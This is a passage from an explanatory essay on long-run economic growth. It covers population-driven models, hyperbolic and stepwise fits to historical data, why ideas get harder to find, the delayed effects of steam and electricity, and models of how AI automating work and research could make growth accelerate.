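Ideas cross borders, so the model also does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use inventions from everywhere. Research productivity can also vary with income and institutions. China's population of 160 million in 1600 therefore did not guarantee that it would take off first.

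### A million years of population data

Kremer tested the prediction with estimates of world population going back to one million BC. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people raised annual population growth by 0.52 percentage points. The table compares the regression line with the data for selected dates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until next estimate (percent a year) | Growth on Kremer's line |
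|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Kremer attributes the large deviation from the line after 1600 to the Thirty Years' War in Europe and the fall of the Ming dynasty in China.

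The fit is weaker evidence about the distant past than it seems. In 4000 BC, population grew many times faster than the line implies, but the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it barely affects the regression. The large growth rates of recent centuries largely determine the line. The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected, in a draft of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the main regression shows only that population growth has increased, which everybody knew. That is a little harsh, because Kremer found a similar relationship in three other sets of population estimates and in the data after 200 BC alone.

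Kremer's other test uses regions that had no contact with each other. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
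|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 |

The regions' level of technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerangs and spear-throwers of the mainland and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

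This is better evidence than the regression, because a general rise in growth rates over time cannot explain differences between regions. But there are only five regions, and size brought other advantages. For example, a larger landmass usually has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the Americas badly. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density, it predicted only about a sixth of the density estimated for the Americas.

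### How incomes escaped

In the simple model, population adjusts immediately, so income per person never rises. If α is one-third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income from rising. That requires population growth of only 0.3 percent a year when technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, but 6 percent when technology improves by 2 percent, which is faster than real populations can grow. As technology sped up, population growth eventually fell behind and income per person began to rise.

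A later model, the unified growth theory of Oded Galor and David Weil (2000), describes this escape in more detail. In it, a growing population gradually speeds up technological progress until education becomes worth paying for, because educated people cope better with change. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on each. The children's education speeds up technological progress further, and population growth slows enough that it no longer cancels out the gains in income.

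Charles Jones (2001) kept Kremer's loop between people and ideas, and fitted a model to population and income since 25,000 BC. He found that the loop alone was not enough to produce the takeoff in his simulation. The largest contribution came from an increase in the share of output that went to inventors, which he linked to better property rights. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (2002) modelled an economy with two ways of producing, one that needs land and one that needs only labour and capital. At first, only the land-using method is profitable. The other improves until firms start to use it, and fixed land then stops holding incomes down. Their model shows how an economy would switch, but takes the improvement in technology as given.

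All three models can produce thousands of years of stagnation followed by a takeoff. They explain why a takeoff could happen somewhere, but not why it began in England around 1600. The British causes already discussed may help explain that.

### Falling birth rates

Higher incomes eventually stopped leading to more children. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows quickly for a time, and then birth rates fall too. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on childcare. Parents also spend more on each child's education. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in 2015–20.

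In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas until about 1880. The demographic transition then broke this loop, as people in the richest economies used higher output to live better instead of having larger families. World population growth kept rising for longer because poorer countries went through the transition later. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

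In 1960, just before the population growth rate peaked, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Slate Star Codex's *1960* notes that their equation stopped working almost as soon as they published it, and world population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

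### One continuous acceleration

Total output kept growing quickly after population slowed, so some researchers have looked for the same pattern there. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In simplified form, it is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is usually negative because skills, equipment and knowledge decay. Average growth is constant if B is zero, but a larger economy grows faster if B is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the main term in the growth rate by about 46 percent.

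The random shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and their effects carry over into later growth. Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories. In some, output took off before 3000 BC, and in others it had still not taken off by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model fits the broad historical pattern well.

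The median simulation started from output in 2019 and reached infinite output in 2047. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, since the earth has limited energy and materials, but he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. When he changed a related model so that production used up natural resources, output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero.

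The date at which output becomes infinite also depends on the formula. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can keep accelerating without output ever becoming infinite. For instance, if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of output, it rises forever but output is finite at every date. If the growth rate depends on a power of output, as in Roodman's formula, output reaches infinity at a finite date whenever B is above zero.

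The model also had trouble predicting the two periods most relevant here, the Industrial Revolution and the decades since 1990. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a break from the earlier pattern and not just chance. Since 1990, output has been lower than predicted. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which according to the model should have raised the growth rate by almost half, but growth did not speed up.

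As a result, the date when the model predicts infinite output keeps moving later. With data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, and with an older set of output estimates it was 2022. The model does even worse when fitted to world GDP per capita. Its median simulation reaches infinity before 6600 BC, because one smooth curve cannot easily produce both thousands of years of flat output per person and a sudden rise.

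### Separate steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides history into periods of steady growth, or "modes", each much faster than the last. He compares two versions of this model. His preferred version has three modes and lets one change into the next either quickly or slowly. The other adds four modes together.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Doubling time, four modes added |
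|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

When an economy combines several growth modes, total growth can accelerate sharply without any sudden event. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 percent of an economy and grows by 10 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total growth is at first just under 1.1 percent, too small a difference to notice. After about 54 years, the new sector is half the economy and total growth is 5.5 percent. Hanson suggests that a new mode might become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

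Both versions fit the data much better than the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Their average error is under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the hyperbola, but they have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. The preferred version treats the change from farming to industry as still under way, so it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years and implies that growth should have kept rising. Output took 19 years to double after 2000, which fits the other version better.

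Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, gives another stepwise account. He finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, rather than by a constant percentage, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. On this account, percentage growth slows between steps, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would keep rising.

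### How weak are the ancient figures?

Ancient population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because authors often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all relied on, wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman cites an uncertainty of 25 percent for world population in 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

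The output figures add little independent evidence, because until about 1800 they are mostly population multiplied by a nearly constant income. There are almost no direct estimates of world income before 1500, so Roodman assumed $400 per person in 10,000 BC and filled most later gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, even though the Black Death raised wages in England.

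Hanson's figures have other problems. His doubling time for hunting and gathering relies heavily on an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the land area and population density behind this estimate multiply to almost 10 million, which would mean population fell before farming began. For later dates, Hanson used a series by DeLong (1998), who multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better goods. This adjustment follows Nordhaus's argument about the price of light, but it also makes the step to industry look larger.

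Errors of this size don't put the acceleration in doubt. World output rose about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, as a commenter on Garfinkel's essay pointed out. Roodman's figures show that it grew about 49-fold, and no plausible correction could account for the difference.

The errors do matter for the shape of the acceleration, which depends on growth in the long middle of the record. Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated the equivalent of Roodman's B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes proportionality, where B is 1, but includes steady exponential growth and a mild acceleration. He added that the data were too poor for the result to mean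 much. He thinks early growth may have been too irregular for any simple curve to describe, with different obstacles holding it back in different periods.

A curve can also fit well by accident. Kremer found that growth rates increase with population, but he acknowledged that a suitable exponential function of the calendar year can fit them just as well. Charts of hyperbolic growth often exaggerate the fit by measuring time backwards from the predicted end date on a logarithmic scale. This compresses thousands of years into a small space, so that even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line.

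### What would another speed-up look like?

If growth follows a single accelerating curve, it should already be speeding up again. Each decade of steady growth is evidence against this model, unless the recent slowdown is temporary. That is possible, since some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, but the model does not explain why a temporary slowdown would occur.

If growth comes in steps, we should expect decades of steady growth between them, and that steadiness is little evidence of when the next step will come. Hanson estimated the size of the next step by assuming that it would speed up growth by about the same factor as earlier steps did. World output would then double every one to two weeks. In a later version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. The caution is justified, because the record contains only two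 such steps (Hanson adds a third from the growth of animal brains). His dates for the next step are also sensitive to small choices in method. If the industrial mode produced as much growth as earlier modes did before ending, the next step should have come in 1976 or 1996. A slightly different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman points out that a series of steps, each a hundred times faster than the last, would also lead to near-infinite growth. But he considers it quite plausible that all the steps are in the past.

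Davidson gives some weight to both the long acceleration and the steady 2 percent growth of the richest economies. He relies more on the recent trend for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long one for distant dates. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. Neither trend is a safe guide alone. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the trend in output per person from the previous few centuries would have missed the takeoff. Extending the long acceleration from 1960 would have led a forecaster to predict a boom that did not happen.

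Knowing why growth accelerated is more useful than knowing the shape of the curve. If growth accelerated because higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas, the acceleration should have ended when birth rates fell, which is roughly what happened. Under this explanation, growth could accelerate again only if higher output again increased whatever produces ideas, for example if machines could do the work of researchers.

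## Why has growth in the richest economies stayed near 2 percent?

Growth has probably stayed near 2 percent because the richest economies kept adding people to work on new ideas while each improvement became harder to find. Long after their invention, electricity and computers each raised productivity growth for about a decade, but neither clearly changed the long-run trend. The share of workers in research can't rise forever, so economists who accept this explanation expect growth to slow unless AI or something else offsets this limit.

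### The American record

The United States has been a frontier economy since the late nineteenth century. Jones (2025) points out in *AI and Economic Growth* that its income per person has stayed close to a path of 2 percent annual growth through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. The largest departure was the Great Depression, when GDP per capita fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but it was back near its old path by the early 1940s.

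Productivity growth was less steady. Output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, then by about half that for two decades. The table shows the slowdown and the revival that followed, in percent a year. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) adapted these estimates from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
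|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From information technology | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Information technology accounts for the whole revival, which ended around 2004, when growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.5 percent. Other rich countries slowed too. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) counts slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The slowdown after 1973 shows up less in American GDP per capita than in output per hour because a growing share of the population, especially women, took paid work.

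The steady trend is also largely American. In the Maddison figures, British growth more than doubled after 1950, partly because Britain was catching up with American technology. Even American growth rose, from an average of a little under 1.5 percent before 1950 to 2.2 percent from 1950 to 2000. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) reports that Philippon also found a break in productivity around 1930, which he links to electricity. Technology may therefore have affected the trend at least once since 1870.

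### Why ideas need more and more researchers

In semi-endogenous growth theory, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research effort. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a simple version in which income depends on the total stock of ideas, A, because any number of people can use the same idea. The number of researchers, R, determines how fast that stock grows:

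growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is below one if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth, and more researchers produce faster growth, as in Kremer's model. If β is above zero, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed.

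For A to grow at a constant rate, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). This happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The share of people doing research can't rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population, at a rate of n. If σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, then

long-run growth of income per person = (λσ / β) × n

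Moving more people into research therefore raises the level of GDP per capita but not its long-run growth rate. Better education has the same effect, since the number of years a researcher can spend in school is limited. The formula, like Kremer's, applies to all countries that share ideas as a group, not to each one separately.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether β is zero. It measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and compared that effort with the resulting growth. American research effort has increased more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed flat or fallen. Growth per unit of research effort halved about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

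The same pattern appears in individual technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. If λ is one, the data imply a β of about 0.2 for chips, 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary from an American research centre, questions whether constant percentage growth is the right benchmark. In Philippon's additive account, for instance, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. With a constant number of researchers, this corresponds to a β of one. For the whole economy, β is estimated at 3, so even the absolute gains from a given amount of research have shrunk. The objection is stronger for chips, because the number of transistors added per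 researcher rose enormously.

Other economists have suggested that research only looks less productive because researchers now work on more products. But Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity within individual crops and firms too. A harder objection to answer is that official figures miss much inventive work, such as starting a new kind of company. If that work grew more slowly than formal research, the estimates overstate how quickly ideas have become harder to find.

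### If the number of researchers stops rising

Population growth is the only permanent source of growth in this theory, but Jones attributes to it only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. The growing share of people in research contributed 0.7 points. Another 0.3 came from better use of talent, mainly because women and Black Americans gained access to jobs that discrimination had closed to them. The rest came from better education and a rising share of the population in work.

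All of these except population growth must eventually stop. Long-run growth would then be only about 0.3 percent a year. Jones describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and it depends on his choice of one-third for λσ/β. If the true value were two-thirds, long-run growth would be about 0.7 percent, still far below 2. Fernald and Jones had earlier estimated, in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), that education and the rising share of people in research accounted for more than three-quarters of growth since 1950.

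If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would fade slowly. Suppose new ideas initially add 1 percent a year to income and β is 3. The contribution from ideas would fall to 0.5 percent a year after 33 years and to 0.25 percent after a century, though income would keep rising. If the number of researchers instead shrank by 1 percent a year, new ideas could never raise income by more than about 59 percent in total. Birth rates in rich countries are already low enough that their populations would eventually shrink without immigration.

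Research employment is still growing, but more slowly. In the United States, it grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD as a whole, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though some Chinese research has probably gone into catching up with existing technology.

Many talented people also never become inventors. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and China and India together have more than twice as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined. By Jones' figures, tripling the number of researchers in the world would eventually make everyone about 44 percent richer, which could delay a slowdown for decades.

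The theory doesn't explain why growth has been 2 percent rather than 1 or 3. In Jones' accounts, the figure is the sum of several temporary trends that happened to offset one another. If he is right, the long straight line on the chart is partly a coincidence and weak evidence that growth will stay at 2 percent.

### Steam and electricity arrived late

Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They can take decades to affect national productivity. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam power, including its use in railways, contributed very little to British labour productivity growth until 1830.

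| Period | Contribution of steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam power was at first too expensive for most uses. One horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but mills could not use them profitably until engineers developed better boilers in the 1840s. Railways provided about two-thirds of steam's contribution between 1850 and 1870. Crafts (2004) later added steamships to the estimates and still found that steam's contribution peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

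These figures leave out indirect effects, such as the larger factories and towns that steam made possible. Crafts thinks most of those effects came after 1850, so including them would make steam's impact appear even later.

Information technology added more to annual growth between 1974 and 1990 than steam did even at its peak. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which raises the computer figure by nearly 0.2 percentage points, but information technology's contribution is still larger without that adjustment. Computers therefore raised growth quickly compared with steam, even though Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

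The economic historian Paul David explained Solow's puzzle in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises David's evidence. Around 1900, two decades after the invention of a practical light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s.

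In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who bought an electric motor often put it in the engine's place and kept the shafts. Later, they used one motor for each group of machines. The largest gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

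Without overhead shafts, factories no longer needed several storeys or such strong walls. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and repair one section without stopping the rest. But a company with a working steam-powered factory had little reason to tear it down, and architects and engineers had to learn to design the new ones.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent in the same decade.

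Electricity was probably not the only cause. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. TFP grew more slowly across the private sector than in manufacturing, at about 2 percent a year in the 1920s, because farming and several other industries gained much less.

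### The productivity J-curve

New technologies can also distort productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and moves ten of them from making goods to redesigning its operations around a new technology. Its output falls by 10 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing something valuable, but national accounts mostly leave it out. When the redesign is finished, output jumps, and the gain appears in the statistics without the investment that produced it.

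In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity first dips below its true path and later rises. They estimate the missing investment from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment raises a firm's market value by more than a dollar, they attribute the excess to training, new procedures and other intangible assets that accompany the equipment.

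With this correction, American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Corrected TFP growth between those dates was therefore about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official rate. The correction explains only a small part of the slowdown after 2004, because it also raises growth before then. Share prices can also be high because a firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would then overestimate intangible investment.

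In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing. The J-curve gives a reason to expect gains later, but it can't show in advance that they will come, because weak early productivity growth looks the same whether or not a technology will later raise productivity.

### Gordon's one-time inventions

The economist Robert Gordon doubts there will be another surge in growth as large as the one electricity brought. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Running water, for example, ended the work of carrying water into the house. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and has hardly become faster since. Computers mostly changed entertainment, communication and office work, so their effect on productivity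 was smaller and faded within about a decade.

Gordon also expected an ageing population and slower gains in education to hold growth back. He projected that American GDP per capita would grow only about 0.8 percent a year between 2015 and 2040, but growth has so far been well above that. His history of the great inventions is persuasive, but his forecast requires judging how important future inventions will be, and an observer in 1870 could not have done that for electricity.

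### Is AI different from earlier technologies?

One could infer from this record that AI will keep growth near 2 percent for a few more decades, as electricity and computers did. Without computers, productivity would apparently have grown more slowly between 1974 and 2001, when everything except information technology contributed only about 0.65 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Crafts warns that his figures overstate this loss, because firms without computers to buy would have invested in something else. Nobody knows how large the overstatement is.

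The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects somewhat more from AI. Following Philippon, it expects a general-purpose technology to increase the amount productivity rises each year. AI would then raise the growth rate, possibly by a lot, but only temporarily.

The other inference is that the record is a poor guide because earlier technologies left most of the thinking to people. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, and computers replaced routine calculation. Researchers remained human, so their number ultimately depended on population. If AI systems could do research, they would add to R in the equation above, and people can build computers much faster than they can raise and educate children. Crafts argued in 2021 that the Industrial Revolution mattered most because it brought a new method of invention, and that AI might bring another. An article in the magazine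 of the International Monetary Fund makes the same case (IMF 2025).

However, AI differs from earlier technologies only in degree. Better scientific instruments and computers also automated parts of research, as Jones notes in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, but American growth did not speed up. To speed up growth, AI would have to take over far more of research than those tools did, because the tasks left to people could otherwise limit progress.

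Jones takes both inferences seriously. He said in 2025 that years of studying the 2 percent trend had biased him towards the pessimistic one. But he now expected AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily within five. One reason was that in late 2024, an OpenAI model took five minutes to solve a problem in growth theory that had taken him a couple of hours. He added that he had been lucky with that first attempt and that the model also made mistakes. In 2026, he called faster growth from automating intelligence "distinctly possible", and still described "business as usual" as a pessimistic but possible outcome.

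## How could AI make growth accelerate?

Growth could accelerate if machines did enough of the work that people do now, because an economy could then use its output to build more machines to do that work. The effect would be stronger if machines also did research, since higher output would then bring more ideas. In one 2026 model, growth would keep speeding up once AI did about 13 percent of the work in production and research. That figure depends heavily on how much research improves computer chips, and economists know this only roughly. Nobody has yet measured the share of work that the model's formula uses.

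### Why investment alone cannot sustain growth

Robert Solow published the standard model of growth in 1956, a year before the paper on growth accounting. Output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of income, about 0.4 if labour earns 60 percent. With a fixed number of workers, doubling capital raises output by only about 32 percent, because each worker has twice as many machines but no more hours to use them.

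Suppose an economy saves 24 percent of its output each year, 6 percent of its capital wears out each year, and its capital is worth three years' output. Investment then equals 8 percent of the capital stock, so the stock grows by 2 percent. Output grows more slowly than capital, so investment shrinks relative to the capital stock. Once capital is worth four years' output, investment only replaces what wears out, and output stops growing at about 21 percent above its starting level. With a higher saving rate, output would still stop growing, but at a higher level.

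Long-run growth therefore has to come from technology. If A improves by 1.2 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 2 percent, because some of the extra output becomes new capital.

### When machines can do the labour

If machines could do every job, the number of workers would no longer be fixed. Capital would not have diminishing returns, and the model would become

output = A × K

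growth rate = saving rate × A − share of capital that wears out

In the example, a unit of capital initially produces a third of a unit of output per year, so this economy would grow by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Full automation removes the ceiling on growth but does not by itself make growth fast. To grow by 30 percent a year with the same rates of saving and wear, the economy would need each unit of capital to produce 1.5 units of output per year. The speed of growth depends on how much it costs to build a machine that can do a person's job.

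Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated that cost. In their model, savings pay for both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology stays constant. Total output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save. They took a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Enough hardware and electricity to match it would cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent, which is normal for a rich country, would be sufficient. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the condition holds only if people save everything they produce.

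If hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, they could make up for a tenfold error in about eight years. But the calculation also assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. A spot-welding robot costs around $100,000.

AI workers would not be counted in the population, so their output would raise GDP per capita. One objection is that a much larger workforce using existing technology would mostly make more of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this, but point out that giving everyone in a country the living standards of its richest residents would multiply its GDP many times over without any new technology, though it might need more land and energy than the country has.

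Trammell and Korinek show that if wages keep rising, employers will eventually switch to robots even if robots never get cheaper. If a robot costs 20 times too much today and wages grow by 2 percent a year, the switch would take about 150 years. Progress in AI would make it happen sooner. Robert Allen used the same reasoning about wages and the price of machines to explain the spinning jenny.

If technology also keeps improving after the switch, A rises and growth accelerates. Saving less would not normally prevent this, because the return on saving would rise too.

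### When machines do research

Research changes the result because a new idea makes every machine more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divided research into many tasks and asked what happens as machines take them over.

Gradual automation can keep economic growth steady. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100 essential tasks, ten to a task. Once machines do 50 of the tasks, there are 20 researchers for each remaining one, and 40 once machines do 75. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per task grows exponentially even though nobody joins the profession. Automation could therefore substitute for the increase in researchers that has sustained economic growth so far, without raising that growth above 2 percent.

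Full automation has much larger effects. If machines did all production while technology improved at a steady rate, the growth rate would rise without limit, but output would be finite at every date. If machines did all research, output could reach infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. This requires that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. In the earlier research equation, growth of A = R^λ × A^(−β), β has to be below one if λ is one.

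Aghion and colleagues also found that a singularity is possible without full automation. Let α now stand for the share of production tasks that machines do, f for the share of research tasks they do, and σ for how strongly ideas raise output. With a fixed human workforce, output heads for a singularity if

σ × f / ((1 − α) × β) > 1

If α, f and β are all one-half and σ is one, the left side equals two, so half of the tasks are more than enough. The condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work.

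Estimates for the whole economy are less favourable. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 3. If machines do 40 percent of production tasks and all research, the left side is only 0.56. For growth to accelerate, machines would have to do more than two-thirds of production as well as all research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if production still depended on people, automating research would raise long-run growth from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it.

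Automated research might be more likely to accelerate growth than these historical estimates suggest. The average ability of researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI system. Trammell and Korinek cite a study which found that, without the decline in ability, a given increase in research effort would have raised technology almost twice as much. Large AI systems could also share information faster than teams of people, and perhaps combine more ideas at once. But research may depend on information that only the wider economy generates, such as what people learn by using a product.

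Adding researchers might also help less than this theory assumes. If experiments have to be done in sequence, doubling the number of researchers could mostly lead to duplicated work. Firms may invest less in research when rivals can replace their products within months, because each invention earns profits for a shorter time. In either case, growth might stay bounded even if AI researchers were very cheap.

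### The argument for explosive growth

Much of the current debate starts from Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which connected these models with the long acceleration of world output. If output could pay for more AI systems, and those systems produced more ideas, a feedback loop like the one that the demographic transition broke would begin. Models built to explain steady modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year) once capital can replace labour.

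Such growth would be far outside experience. Even China, which could copy existing technology, never sustained much more than 10 percent a year. The Open Philanthropy report answers that past accelerations were unprecedented too, so the same objection would have ruled them out. Another objection is that output cannot become infinite. The report replies that a model can describe the early part of a process well and fail later, when the process meets physical limits. These replies leave the possibility open, but they are not evidence that AI will produce such growth.

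The report put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one-third. Together, these give a probability of more than 10 percent, although an appendix puts it at about 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu later described the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century as "about even". They also considered a one-time jump in output, which might rise a hundredfold if machines could do 90 percent of tasks almost without limit. If this happened within about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year. They trust this argument least, because it requires a vast supply of AI labour.

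### Software, chips and everything else

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Software and chips have improved much faster, for a given amount of research, than technology in general. Both also increase the amount of work that AI can do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore modelled several kinds of research that affect one another. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if

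fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of the labour tasks in production that AI does | Varies |
| fS | Share of software research that AI does | Varies |
| fH | Share of hardware research that AI does | Varies |
| fA | Share of all other research that AI does | Varies |
| βS | How quickly software ideas get harder to find | 1 |
| βH | How quickly hardware ideas get harder to find | 0.2 |
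| βA | How quickly other ideas get harder to find | 3.1 |
| 1 − α | Labour's share of income | About 0.6 |

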